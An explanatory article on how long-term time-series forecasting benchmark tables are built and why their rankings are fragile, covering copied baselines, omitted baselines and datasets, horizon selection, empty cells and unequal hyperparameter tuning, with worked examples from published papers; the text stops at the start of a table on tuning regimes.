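# Reporting standards and reproducibility problems in published forecasting benchmark tables

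## How a forecasting benchmark table is made

Time-series forecasting means estimating a quantity's future values from its past ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from the demand of recent weeks. In long-term forecasting, a machine-learning model usually predicts between 96 and 720 future time steps at once. Researchers who propose a new model support it with a benchmark table, which gives the forecast errors of several models on the same public datasets. One column shows the new model's errors, and the others show those of the baselines, the existing or simple methods that the new model should improve on.

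The numbers in such a table depend on more than the design of the models. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained more than 3,500 networks to compare five leading models on 14 datasets and found no consistent winner. Yet the papers that introduced PatchTST, TimeMixer and TimeXer, three of the five, had each reported that its own model had the lowest squared error in more than four fifths of comparisons.

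### Windows, splits and errors

A forecasting benchmark starts with a long recording of several variables, or channels. ETTh1, one of the most common datasets, holds seven measurements from an electricity transformer, taken every hour for 17,420 hours. Researchers cut the recording into windows. Each window has an input of *L* past steps, called the look-back window, and a target of the next *H* steps, where *H* is the horizon. Successive windows start one step apart, so neighbouring windows share all but one of their time steps.

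Before training, researchers divide the recording by date. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026), a survey of small forecasting models, gives the usual proportions. For the ETT datasets, the first 12 months are used for training, the next four for validation and the next four for testing. In the hourly sets, these parts contain 8,640, 2,880 and 2,880 hours, and the last 3,020 hours go unused. Most other datasets follow a 70/10/20 split. Researchers fit the model's weights on the training part and use the validation part to decide when to stop training and which hyperparameters to keep. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or model size. The published error is computed on the test part. A random split would make the test unreliable, because nearly identical windows would appear in both the training and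 test parts.

Channels come in different units, so researchers standardise each one. They subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, taking both from the training part alone so that nothing about the test period enters the calculation. (Many models also apply instance normalisation, which rescales each input window separately and reverses the step afterwards.) The published errors stay on this standardised scale. The two usual measures are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error:

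$$e_{w,t,k}=\hat{y}_{w,t,k}-y_{w,t,k},\qquad \mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w,t,k}e_{w,t,k}^{2},\qquad \mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w,t,k}\lvert e_{w,t,k}\rvert$$

Here *e* is the difference between the forecast *ŷ* and the true value *y* in test window *w*, at step *t* of the horizon and in channel *k*. *N*, the number of these differences, is the number of test windows times *H* times the number of channels. Lower is better for both MSE and MAE. An MSE of 0.223 means that, averaged over channels, the squared error is 22.3% of a channel's variance in the training period. Squaring gives large errors more weight. For example, two errors of 0.1 and 0.5 have an MAE of 0.3 and an MSE of 0.13, and the larger error accounts for 96% of the MSE.

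A single cell in a benchmark table averages a large number of errors. *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for forecasting methods, uses the example of ETTh2 with a horizon of 336. The test part has 2,880 hours, which gives 2,880 − 336 + 1 = 2,545 windows. With seven channels, one MSE is an average over about six million squared errors. These errors are far from independent, because the test part can hold only eight non-overlapping 336-hour targets.

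### The usual datasets

Eight datasets recur in paper after paper. Ait Yahia and colleagues give their dimensions:

| Dataset | Contents | Channels | Interval | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Loads and oil temperature of electricity transformers | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same measurements, taken more often | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 |
| Weather | Meteorological readings | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 |
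| Electricity | Consumption of individual customers | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 |
| Traffic | Road occupancy at freeway sensors | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 |
| Exchange | Currency exchange rates | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 |

Four of the eight datasets are ETT sets, which cover only two electricity transformers, each at two sampling rates. Every dataset has a daily cycle except Exchange, which has no stable period. Electricity and Traffic also have a weekly cycle.

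In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) trace the standard form of the table to Informer, a forecasting network that Haoyi Zhou and colleagues published in 2021. The Informer paper also set out an evaluation procedure with fixed datasets, preset horizons, and MSE and MAE averaged over windows. Later researchers had a strong reason to keep this procedure, because it let them compare their models with Informer and with every other model tested the same way. The standard horizons are now 96, 192, 336 and 720. Researchers now often adopt the procedure by citing earlier papers. For example, Zexer and Azencot (2026), in *XCTFormer*, take their seven datasets from the Autoformer paper and their look-back window and horizons from the TimesNet paper. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto grant that standardisation made models easier to compare, but they object that it also narrowed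 attention to two error measures on a handful of datasets.

### Reading one table

Choi, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Most-Recent Anchoring with Recurrent Ordering for Time Series Forecasting*, introduced MARO, a network that processes the look-back window from its most recent stretch backwards. Their summary table sets it beside six other neural forecasters. These are the MSE columns:

| Dataset | MARO (new) | SRSNet | TimeKAN | Amplifier | iTransformer | TimeMixer | PatchTST |
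|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT (average) | **0.329** | <u>0.335</u> | 0.340 | 0.346 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.343 |
| Weather | **0.223** | <u>0.225</u> | 0.226 | **0.223** | 0.230 | <u>0.225</u> | **0.223** |
| Electricity | **0.155** | <u>0.160</u> | 0.163 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.184 | 0.170 |
| Traffic | **0.372** | <u>0.391</u> | 0.419 | 0.412 | 0.397 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| Solar | <u>0.186</u> | **0.183** | 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.200 |
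| Best / total | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 |

Each row is a dataset and each column a model. Bold marks the lowest error in a row and underlining the second lowest. Each error is an average over the four horizons, and the ETT row also averages over the four ETT datasets, so each of its cells combines 16 results. The table includes Solar, the output of 137 photovoltaic plants, where many others include Exchange. The bottom row gives each model's win count, the number of cells in which it has the lowest error. The win counts add up to seven for five datasets because Choi and colleagues credit all three models that tie on Weather. Their appendix gives the results without averaging, and MARO has the lowest MSE in 20 of the 32 combinations of dataset and horizon.

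Papers differ in what they tally in a table's count row. *Enhancing Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Global Temporal Retrieval* (2026) counts how often a model ranks among the top two, while *SAGE* (Fan and Le, 2026) counts first places among dataset averages. The new model does not always have the highest count. Zexer and Azencot print a count row in which their own model has no first places, and they describe it as second-best on eight of ten measures.

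The margins are often tiny. On Weather, six of the seven models lie between 0.223 and 0.226. Fan and Le's model is marked in bold as the best on ETTm1 with an MSE of 0.384, against 0.385 for three of its baselines, a difference of about a quarter of one percent. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto show a typical table in which three recent methods score 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on ETTm1 at the shortest horizon, and they ask what has improved when a model lowers the MSE by 0.003. Some margins are larger, such as MARO's lead of about five percent on Traffic, 0.372 against 0.391. But when models differ only in the third decimal, even a clerical discrepancy can change their ranking. MARO's average on Electricity is 0.155 in the main table and 0.153 in a later table of the same paper, which compares the full model with versions that lack one component.

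### The decisions behind a cell

MARO and PatchTST tie at 0.223 on Weather. The tie depends on at least five decisions, and changing any one of them could have broken it.

1. Which models appear in the table? The paper that introduced SRSNet, *Enhancing Time Series Forecasting through Selective Representation Spaces* (2025), compares it with ten baselines. Choi and colleagues kept five of the ten and added SRSNet itself.
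2. How much tuning did each model get? Choi and colleagues tried 30 hyperparameter settings of MARO for every dataset and horizon. The baselines have whatever tuning they received elsewhere.
3. How much of the past did each model receive? For MARO the look-back window could be 96, 336 or 512 steps, whichever suited the dataset and horizon. Fan and Le gave every model 96.
4. On what scale do the errors stand? The usual answer is the standardised one, which depends on the training period chosen for the mean and the standard deviation.
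5. Which test windows count? Test code handles windows in batches, and Qiu and colleagues point out that many implementations discard the last batch if it is incomplete.

After all this, someone still has to choose what to average and apply a rule for bold type.

### Copied baseline numbers

Choi and colleagues trained MARO themselves and copied the baseline results in the table above from the SRSNet paper. They also copied baseline results from earlier publications for a second set of experiments, on short-term traffic forecasts. Zexer and Azencot took baseline results from the paper on TimeMixer++, another forecasting network, where they could, and otherwise from each baseline's original paper. Both papers state plainly where the numbers in these tables came from.

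The practice saves a great deal of computing. Testing thirty settings for each of eight datasets and four horizons takes 960 training runs for MARO alone, and the same search for six baselines would have added 5,760. Fan and Le report that 651 configurations of their own model took roughly 1,000 hours on a single graphics processor. The practice is also arguably fairer, because the results in a baseline's original paper come from the people who knew that model best and wanted it to do well, whereas a hurried retraining by someone else may make it look worse than it is.

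A result copied from another paper is valid only under the conditions that produced it. SRSNet's average MSE on ETTh1 is 0.404 in the paper by Choi and colleagues and 0.442 in the one by Fan and Le. The two tables allow different look-back windows, which alone could explain the gap. The gap is almost five times the 0.008 margin by which MARO beats SRSNet on that dataset. A reader who moved either number into the other table would get a wrong ranking even with correct arithmetic. Brigato and colleagues raise the same concern more generally, saying that published results for the same model vary and that papers rely on earlier studies that tuned their models differently.

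Errors can spread this way too. With a look-back window of 96, Fan and Le and *Enhancing Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Global Temporal Retrieval* report identical MSEs on ETTh1 for three baselines: 0.456 for the linear model DLinear, 0.469 for PatchTST and 0.454 for iTransformer. Independent training runs are unlikely to agree to three decimal places on all three models, so these numbers probably share a source. But the corresponding MAEs are 0.449, 0.450 and 0.442 in Fan and Le's table and 0.452, 0.455 and 0.448 in the other. At least one of the tables therefore probably mixes results from different runs or contains copying mistakes, which a reader could not detect from either table alone.

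Reusing old results can preserve a known fault. Ait Yahia and colleagues traced the practice of discarding the last test batch to Informer's code. They found that the public code for a later model, xPatch, still does this by default. According to its documentation, the setting is there to match the published baselines. xPatch's developers point to a separate set of results obtained without discarding the batch. Correcting the fault in only one column would have made the comparison less fair, and correcting it in every column requires rerunning every baseline.

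Some researchers run the baselines themselves. The paper on PhaseFormer, a small forecasting network, reports baselines that its authors ran from the official code, all with a look-back window of 720. Ait Yahia and colleagues found no other paper that compared the smallest models with strong larger ones in this way.

### Leaderboards for pretrained forecasters

All the models so far are trained separately on each dataset. A pretrained forecaster, or time-series foundation model, is trained once on a large collection of series, and its users apply it to new series without retraining. The usual datasets are a poor test of these models because they may already be in that collection. *MoHETS* (2026) includes a table of pretrained forecasters, copied from an earlier paper, in which a dash marks each dataset that was in a model's pre-training data.

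Researchers therefore now compare these models largely on public leaderboards, which are updated as new entries arrive. The four most relevant here are GIFT-Eval, from Salesforce; fev-bench, from Amazon; BOOM, a set of measurements from running software systems, from the monitoring company Datadog; and TIME, a newer benchmark that Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto count among recent efforts to audit datasets and widen the choice of error measures. Each ranks entries by their combined results on a fixed set of tasks, commonly using a relative measure such as MASE, which divides a forecast's absolute error by that of a naive forecast. On a leaderboard, a model's developers don't control several decisions, above all the choice of competitors and datasets, but they still choose the input length (called context length for pretrained models) and the training data.

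### Three meanings of reproducibility

Researchers may mean any of three things when they ask whether a published table is reproducible. The narrowest is whether rerunning the original code with the same data and settings gives the same numbers. A rerun exposes missing settings and transcription errors, but a bug in the code will produce the same wrong number again. The settings must also be known. Ait Yahia and colleagues could not determine which configuration of PhaseFormer produced its published Traffic results, because the released script builds a far larger network than the size given in the paper.

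Reimplementation is a more demanding check. Someone else writes the method afresh from its description, or at least repeats the tuning and testing independently, and checks whether the errors are similar. If they are, the result does not depend on a quirk of the original code. Brigato and colleagues came close to this when they took the five models from a shared code library and retuned them. On the ETT, Electricity and Weather data, they obtained errors similar to or lower than the best in the original papers.

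In the widest sense, a result is reproducible if the new model still beats its baselines on data that played no part in the original claim. Brigato and colleagues' retrained models matched the published errors on the familiar data. But when they added datasets on subjects such as air quality, rainfall and brain activity, the lead that each original paper had claimed for its own model disappeared.

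## Baselines, datasets and horizons left out of the table

Whether a model leads a benchmark table depends on which other models the table includes. In the MARO table above, SRSNet has the lowest MSE on one dataset of five. Without the MARO column, it would lead on four with the same results. In the averages that Brigato and colleagues computed over 14 datasets, iTransformer comes first with an MSE of 0.570, largely because of a single dataset. Without iTransformer, TimeXer would come first with an MSE of 0.712, which is 25% higher.

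The SRSNet paper could not have included MARO, which did not exist yet. But anyone who builds such a table must also choose among older models, dozens of datasets and several horizons. Readers can easily miss what was left out, because they have no printed number to check against a source.

### Missing baselines

Qiu and colleagues tested two old methods that the papers introducing PatchTST, FEDformer and Crossformer had all left out. Vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts each channel as a weighted sum of the recent values of all channels. The other method was ordinary linear regression on past values. These are the errors on three datasets, with the lowest in bold:

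| Dataset | VAR | Linear regression | PatchTST | NLinear | FEDformer | Crossformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ (share prices) | **0.462** | 0.616 | 0.567 | 0.522 | 0.547 | 0.745 |
| Wind (energy) | 0.620 | **0.583** | 0.652 | 0.640 | 0.697 | 0.590 |
| ILI (influenza-like illness) | 1.012 | 4.856 | **0.835** | 0.919 | 1.020 | 1.096 |

On NASDAQ, VAR's error is 11% below that of NLinear, a very simple network and the best of the recent models. On Wind, linear regression beats Crossformer by about 1%. But linear regression does badly on ILI, with almost six times PatchTST's error, and on NASDAQ it loses to three of the four recent models. Qiu and colleagues chose these three datasets from a collection of 25 to illustrate the problem, so the table can't show how often a classical method wins. They attribute the omissions to a "stereotype bias" against traditional methods, and also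 to the code of existing benchmark suites, which could not easily run both statistical methods and neural networks because the two are fitted differently.

Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in a more controlled comparison, *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, which gave every model the same inputs and tuned the networks. On Weather, at a horizon of 96, a linear model fitted separately to each channel had the lowest MSE, at 0.144, compared with 0.147 for TimeMixer and 0.148 for PatchTST. They attribute this to Weather's channels measuring different physical quantities, which suits a model with separate weights for each. However, the linear model's MAE was worse than either network's, and on Traffic its MSE was 0.426, compared with 0.345 for PatchTST.

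*Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) describes several papers on forecasting exchange rates years ahead that compared deep networks only with one another. A naive forecast outperformed all of those networks. The paper also tabulates 32 sets of results on the ETT datasets. On ETTh1 at a horizon of 96, the lowest MSE is 0.357, from an automatically configured autoregressive model, which forecasts from a weighted sum of past values. Several neural models are close behind at 0.359 or 0.360. But the numbers come from different papers and reruns, and DLinear appears with three different scores, 0.375, 0.379 and 0.397. The table therefore supports the claim that autoregression is competitive on ETT, but it doesn't establish which model is best.

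Researchers also leave out neural baselines. Brigato and colleagues found that the papers introducing the recent leading models generally omit N-BEATS, a comparatively simple network, though they do include the strongest of the more complex models. Yet N-BEATS came second in both of the long-term comparisons in TSLib, a widely used code library and benchmark. With tuning, its average MSE was 0.313, between PatchTST's 0.305 and iTransformer's 0.317. With the same settings for every model, it scored 0.371, behind iTransformer's 0.342.

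One exception is *Time-LLM* (2023), which introduced a forecaster built on a language model. Its appendix has a table that includes N-BEATS, the related network N-HiTS and three automatic statistical methods. Time-LLM has the lowest error in every case in that table, by an average of more than 22% in MSE. But Saqur and colleagues point out that later studies reported discrepancies when they tried to reproduce Time-LLM's results, so even this fuller comparison may be of limited use.

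A table can also omit a useful baseline, which is the new model with its new component removed. Moretti and colleagues replaced iTransformer's distinctive component, an attention mechanism that combines information across channels, with a plain feedforward layer that treats each channel separately. At a horizon of 96, the MSE fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on Solar and from 0.393 to 0.390 on Traffic. It stayed at 0.171 on Weather and rose by only 0.001 on Electricity. The component contributed little on these datasets, which readers could not have learned from a table that compared iTransformer only with other models.

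### Choosing the datasets

The choice of datasets can change which method looks best in a benchmark table. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025) compared classical and deep-learning methods on a diverse collection of datasets and examined how the ranking changed when only some of them counted. They report that most studies use four datasets. By choosing four datasets to suit each method in turn, they could make 46% of the methods look like the best and put 77% in the top three.

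These figures are less surprising in view of how many selections are possible. There are 1,001 ways to choose four datasets out of 14, and a model has to lead in only one of them. The errors that Brigato and colleagues published for five models are enough to find a winning selection for every one of the five:

| Four datasets selected | Model with lowest average MSE | Its MSE | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
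| AustraliaRainfall, BenzeneConcentration, KDDCup2018, PedestrianCounts | DLinear | 0.535 | 0.547 |
| ETTh1, ETTm1, Weather, PedestrianCounts | PatchTST | 0.331 | 0.341 |
| ETTh1, Exchange, BeijingAir, BenzeneConcentration | iTransformer | 0.429 | 0.449 |
| ETTh2, BenzeneConcentration, KDDCup2018, PedestrianCounts | TimeMixer | 0.427 | 0.442 |
| Weather, Exchange, TDBrain, AustraliaRainfall | TimeXer | 0.684 | 0.691 |

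Each selection covers several subjects, and a reader who saw only one of them would have little reason to object. (The selections avoid ETTm2 and Electricity, for which the published table gives TimeMixer identical figures, probably through a copying mistake.)

This exercise and the percentages from Roque and colleagues both rely on choosing datasets after seeing the results. They show how far selection could distort a ranking, but they aren't evidence that researchers deliberately select datasets this way. Researchers who reuse an earlier paper's datasets haven't searched for favourable ones. However, a small set can still favour a model by chance, and readers can't tell from the table whether the datasets were chosen for their results.

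Roque and colleagues found that using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by approximately 40%. They also found that recent deep-learning methods were highly sensitive to the choice of datasets, while classical methods were more robust. Since most new papers propose deep-learning models, the rank of the proposed model is especially likely to depend on which datasets the table includes.

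Some datasets are left out for good reasons. Brigato and colleagues accept that researchers may omit ILI because it is so small. It has 966 weekly observations, so a 20% test split holds 193, enough for three non-overlapping targets at the longest usual horizon of 60 weeks.

### Dropping a horizon

Most papers report all four standard horizons, but some base their conclusions on only one. The benchmark suite BasicTS+ uses only the 336-step horizon for long-term forecasting. Qiu and colleagues report all four but use only the 96-step results to analyze which models suit which kinds of data.

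To see how much this can matter, Brigato and colleagues took six datasets (the four ETT sets, Weather and Exchange) and removed one horizon at a time. Each average therefore covers 18 combinations of dataset and horizon, which would look like a respectable evaluation in a paper. The MSEs were:

| Horizon removed | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
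| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
| 336 | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

The four cases have three different winners. With all four horizons included, TimeXer leads PatchTST only narrowly, by 0.3839 to 0.3843. The chart these numbers come from omits TimeMixer, whose training broke down on Exchange, where its average MSE was 33,705.

DLinear's win is somewhat suspicious. It is last in the other three cases, and the four averages imply that its error was about 0.68 at a horizon of 336 but only 0.47 at 720. Errors normally grow with the horizon, as they do for the other three models. One very bad result at 336 or an accidental swap of two values could explain the pattern. If two values were swapped, PatchTST would win the third case and there would still be three winners. If not, DLinear won because the omitted horizon happened to contain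 its worst results.

In a later version of the study, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to eight models and about 5,000 trained networks. They again found that slight changes to the experimental set-up could overturn the impression of steady progress.

### Empty cells

Sometimes a table includes both a model and a dataset but has no result for that pair. The model may have run out of memory, exceeded a time limit or crashed. It may not support the dataset's length or number of channels. When researchers copy results from earlier papers, the result they need may never have been published.

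Researchers can fill gaps in a table by running the model themselves, but Moretti and colleagues advise against mixing new results with copied ones unless the set-up is identical. In their experiments, adding calendar information to PatchTST's input lowered its MSE on Traffic from 0.383 to 0.355.

Leaving the cell empty distorts the average instead. If $C_m$ is the set of cells in which model *m* has a result, its plain average is

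$$\bar e_m=\frac{1}{|C_m|}\sum_{c\in C_m} e_{m,c}$$

and the averages of two models are comparable only if their sets of cells are the same. The ETT table of Saqur and colleagues contains a real example. SparseTSF, a network with fewer than 1,000 parameters, has published results there for ETTh1 and ETTh2 but dashes for ETTm1 and ETTm2. The autoregressive model (AR) has results for all four. Averaged over the four horizons, the MSEs are:

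| Model | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | Average of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseTSF | 0.394 | 0.300 | – | – | 0.347 |
| AR | 0.396 | 0.340 | 0.357 | 0.255 | 0.337 |

SparseTSF has the lower error on both datasets where the two models meet, yet AR has the lower average. AR gets credit for ETTm2, where errors are small for almost every model. (When Saqur and colleagues reran SparseTSF, its average on the two hourly datasets rose to 0.375, which is worse than AR's 0.368. The example is about the arithmetic, and doesn't settle which model is better.)

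One fix is to average only over the datasets that both models share. This gives 0.347 for SparseTSF and 0.368 for AR, the right order for these numbers, but it discards half of AR's results. With many models the loss grows quickly, because a dataset is dropped if any model lacks a result on it. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of methods for generating synthetic time series, avoids this loss by removing the incomplete models instead. Its main statistical test compares ranks across datasets and needs a result for every model on every dataset. The test therefore excludes Chronos, which lacks results on two datasets, and TimesFM, which lacks them on three.

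A benchmark can also fill the gap with a fallback score, usually that of a simple baseline, but the choice of baseline can change the ranking. If SparseTSF's gaps are filled with DLinear's published errors, it averages 0.330, ahead of AR's 0.337. If they are filled with the errors of Autoformer, an older and weaker network, it averages 0.402, well behind AR.

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, as its fallback. A model that fails on one of the 100 tasks receives the seasonal naive's error. This suits the benchmark's main measure, the skill score, because a failed task counts as no improvement. The skill score is the average percentage by which a model reduces the seasonal naive's error. The average is geometric, so halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. The benchmark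 also reports a win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. On a failed task, a model ties with the seasonal naive and loses to every model that beat the seasonal naive.

The penalty is mild when failures are rare. An ensemble of statistical methods failed on four tasks and has a skill score of 16.4% for point forecasts. Leaving those tasks out of its average would raise the score to about 17.0%, which would not change its position. Shchur and colleagues also prefer substitution to dropping tasks when test data has leaked, though they use a stronger substitute. Their reasoning, which applies equally to crashes, is that dropping tasks for one model makes its score incomparable with the others, and dropping them for all models shrinks the benchmark with every flawed submission.

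A fallback can still be too generous, because a model that would have done worse than the seasonal naive on some task gains by crashing there. *MarathonTS* applies a harsher rule when a synthetic series is too poor to train a model. The failed cell receives the score expected by chance or the worst score of any method in the same test, whichever is worse. No method can gain by failing under that rule, but it would be a poor way to treat a forecaster that merely ran out of time, since slowness is weak evidence of inaccuracy.

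The easiest fix is to report coverage beside the score. Shchur and colleagues' main results include a column with the number of failures for each model. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that tests pretrained forecasters on data as they arrive, limits the effect of a failed call to that model and task, and records how many results went into each aggregate. Reporting SparseTSF's average as "0.347 (8 of 16 results)" would show readers that it is incomplete, but not whether leaving out the missing results makes the model look better or worse. A fallback together with a failure count, as in fev-bench, is therefore better for a leaderboard. In a paper that compares a handful of models, using the shared subset is simpler and needs no invented scores.

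### Should simple baselines be mandatory?

Saqur and colleagues want every paper on a deep-learning forecaster to include three kinds of baseline: a naive forecast, well-tuned classical models such as ARIMA, and a simple machine-learning model such as DLinear. They ask reviewers to reject papers without adequate comparisons. When a paper makes claims about a specialist field, they also want its table to include models from that field, such as GraphCast for weather. Their weather example is weaker than the rest of their argument, because they object to claims of forecasts 30 days ahead, but the usual Weather dataset has readings every ten minutes, so even 720 steps cover only five days.

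The NeurIPS conference rejected the paper making this demand in 2025, although two of its three reviewers recommended acceptance. The area chair leaned towards rejection, partly because several of the paper's concerns were already familiar. One of the favourable reviewers said that classical methods also have limits when there are many channels or many external inputs.

Every added baseline takes up space and computing time. Space is the weaker reason to leave one out, because a paper can put the extra columns in an appendix, as *Time-LLM* does. Computing time varies by baseline. In Shchur and colleagues' tests, the seasonal naive took a median of 0.5 seconds per 100 series, so there seems little reason to omit it. The statistical ensemble took 147 seconds, while Chronos-2, a large pretrained network, took 0.8 seconds, excluding pretraining. Shchur and colleagues selected models partly by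 whether they could run on a single graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

Some classical baselines don't suit the data. A vector autoregression (VAR) that used the last 24 hours of Traffic would need 20,688 coefficients for each of the 862 channels, but the training set has only about 12,300 hours. It is reasonable to leave out an ordinary VAR there. Saqur and colleagues would allow this, since they ask for baselines suited to the characteristics of the data rather than one list for every paper.

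Baselines can also show how strong a new model is. The eight pretrained forecasters in fev-bench's main results have skill scores between 26.5% and 35.5% for point forecasts, well above the statistical ensemble's 16.4%. Without the ensemble and the seasonal naive in the table, readers could see which pretrained model was ahead, but not whether any of them was worth using.

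## Unequal tuning budgets

A table can include every relevant baseline and still favour the new model if its developers tuned it more than the others. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) lists this first among five flaws in published comparisons, because it makes it hard to tell whether a model did better through its architecture or a lucky search. The imbalance can be unintentional. Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues (2023) point out in *TSPP*, which describes a benchmarking tool from NVIDIA, that researchers have little incentive to reproduce other people's models in their own training set-up.

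### How a hyperparameter search works

Researchers choose which hyperparameters to vary and set a range of values for each. In every trial they pick one value from each range, train the model and measure its validation error. After the last trial they keep the setting with the lowest validation error and compute its test error for the table. The tuning budget consists of the number of trials and the ranges.

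Choi and colleagues varied at least 13 of MARO's hyperparameters in their search, including the learning rate (from 0.00001 to 0.005), the network's width and the number of time steps it treats as one unit. On a dataset with as many channels as Traffic, these ranges allow several million combinations, and the 30 trials covered a tiny fraction of them. Choi and colleagues chose the settings to try with Optuna, a software library that proposes new settings based on earlier results. They then trained each winning setting with three random seeds.

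After the hyperparameter search, some researchers retrain the chosen setting on the training and validation data combined, and others skip this step. Madhusudhanan, Jawed and Schmidt-Thieme (2024) tried both on 20 datasets with a family of simple networks in *Hyperparameter Tuning MLP's for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*. Retraining usually made little difference, but it lowered the MASE from 1.42 to 1.19 on one hourly dataset and raised it from 4.2 to 35.6 on one yearly dataset, where results also varied enormously between seeds.

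### The best of many trials

Extra trials lower the expected error even when two models are identical. Suppose that a model's errors across settings follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*, that the trials are independent, and that validation and test errors agree perfectly. The expected lowest error after *n* trials is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(e_1,\dots,e_n)]=\mu-c(n)\,s,\qquad c(n)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

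where *φ* and *Φ* are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The integral gives the expected largest of *n* standard normal draws. Any of the *n* draws can be the largest, which explains the factor *n*, and the other *n* − 1 must all fall below it, which explains the power of *Φ*. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the smallest draw lies equally far below the mean.

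For a model with a mean MSE of 0.300 and a standard deviation of 0.010, the formula gives:

| Trials | c(n) | Expected lowest MSE | Gain over one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.300 | – |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.288 | 3.9% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.286 | 4.7% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.278 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.275 | 8.4% |

If one research group tries 40 settings of this model and another tries only one, the first will report an error about 7% lower. The first five trials reduce the error more than the next 35 do, so trying even a few settings for each baseline removes much of the unfairness.

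Averaging over datasets doesn't remove the effect, because a separate search for each cell pushes every cell in the same direction. MARO leads SRSNet by 0.006 on the ETT average. If MARO had 30 trials per cell and SRSNet had one, a standard deviation of just 0.003 across settings would produce that lead between equally good models. This example is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened, because SRSNet's developers presumably tuned it too.

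Real errors are rarely normally distributed. A learning rate that is far too high can ruin a run, but no setting can push the error much below what the data allow, so the distribution often has a long tail only toward high errors. The formula then overstates the gain from a large search. It can understate the gain when the search uses an adaptive tool like Optuna, because such tools spend more trials in promising regions.

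### Reporting performance as a function of the budget

Language researchers met this problem earlier. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that papers report expected validation performance, meaning the validation score that the best of *n* trials would reach on average, as a curve over *n*. A researcher who has already run *N* random trials can estimate the whole curve without training anything more. For errors, where lower is better, the estimate is

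$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\min\nolimits_n]=\sum_v v\left(\hat P(V\ge v)^n-\hat P(V>v)^n\right)$$

where *P̂* is the share of the *N* trials whose error *V* meets the condition. The bracket is the estimated probability that *v* is the lowest of *n* errors. For example, if five trials gave MSEs of 0.290, 0.295, 0.300, 0.305 and 0.310, the expected best of two is 0.296.

In one experiment, Dodge, Card and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network to classify the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy below 10 trials, and the neural network did above that. Reporting only the best of the 50 trials would have favored the neural network, even though logistic regression was better for small budgets. They also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference against their list of recommended details,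 and none reported every item.

Their estimator is biased. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* and derived an unbiased alternative. The bias arises because the formula in effect draws trials with replacement, so it can draw the same mediocre trial twice. In the example above, averaging the best result over the ten distinct pairs gives 0.295 rather than 0.296. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators by how often each picked the worse of two models. The two biased estimators made the fewest mistakes, which suggests that low variance matters more than unbiasedness for choosing between models.

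Comparing models across a range of budgets is still useful. *TabPack* (2026), which introduces a method for training many networks together on tabular data, does this with time budgets on 17 datasets. Forecasting tables have room for each model's result at only one budget, and that budget may differ from column to column.

### DLinear on Weather

DLinear's results show how much tuning can matter in forecasting. Brigato and colleagues collected its published MSEs on the Weather dataset at a horizon of 96. Papers that gave all models the same settings report about 0.196, and papers that tuned DLinear report 0.176. In their own experiments, they measured 0.198 with shared settings and 0.168 after a search, which is 15% lower. A good part of this improvement probably comes from longer inputs, since the shared settings limit the input to 96 past steps.

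DLinear still came last of the five models after the search. PatchTST came first with an error of 0.146, and iTransformer's error was 0.164. But tuning lowered DLinear's error by 0.030, more than the 0.022 gap between first and last place. A table with a tuned iTransformer and an untuned DLinear would show iTransformer ahead by 17%, compared with about 2% when both are tuned.

Brigato and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept, covering one model on one dataset at one horizon. The TSLib averages mentioned earlier, in which N-BEATS overtook iTransformer once both were tuned, suggest the same on a larger scale. Tuning lowered the MSE of N-BEATS by 16% and that of iTransformer by only 7%. In the published results that Brigato and colleagues counted, TimeMixer has the lowest MSE in 93.8% of comparisons with shared settings and 81.2% of those with searched settings, so its advantage shrinks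 with tuning but doesn't disappear.

### Four tuning regimes

Forecasting studies use roughly four ways of giving models their settings:

| Regime | Where the settings come from | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
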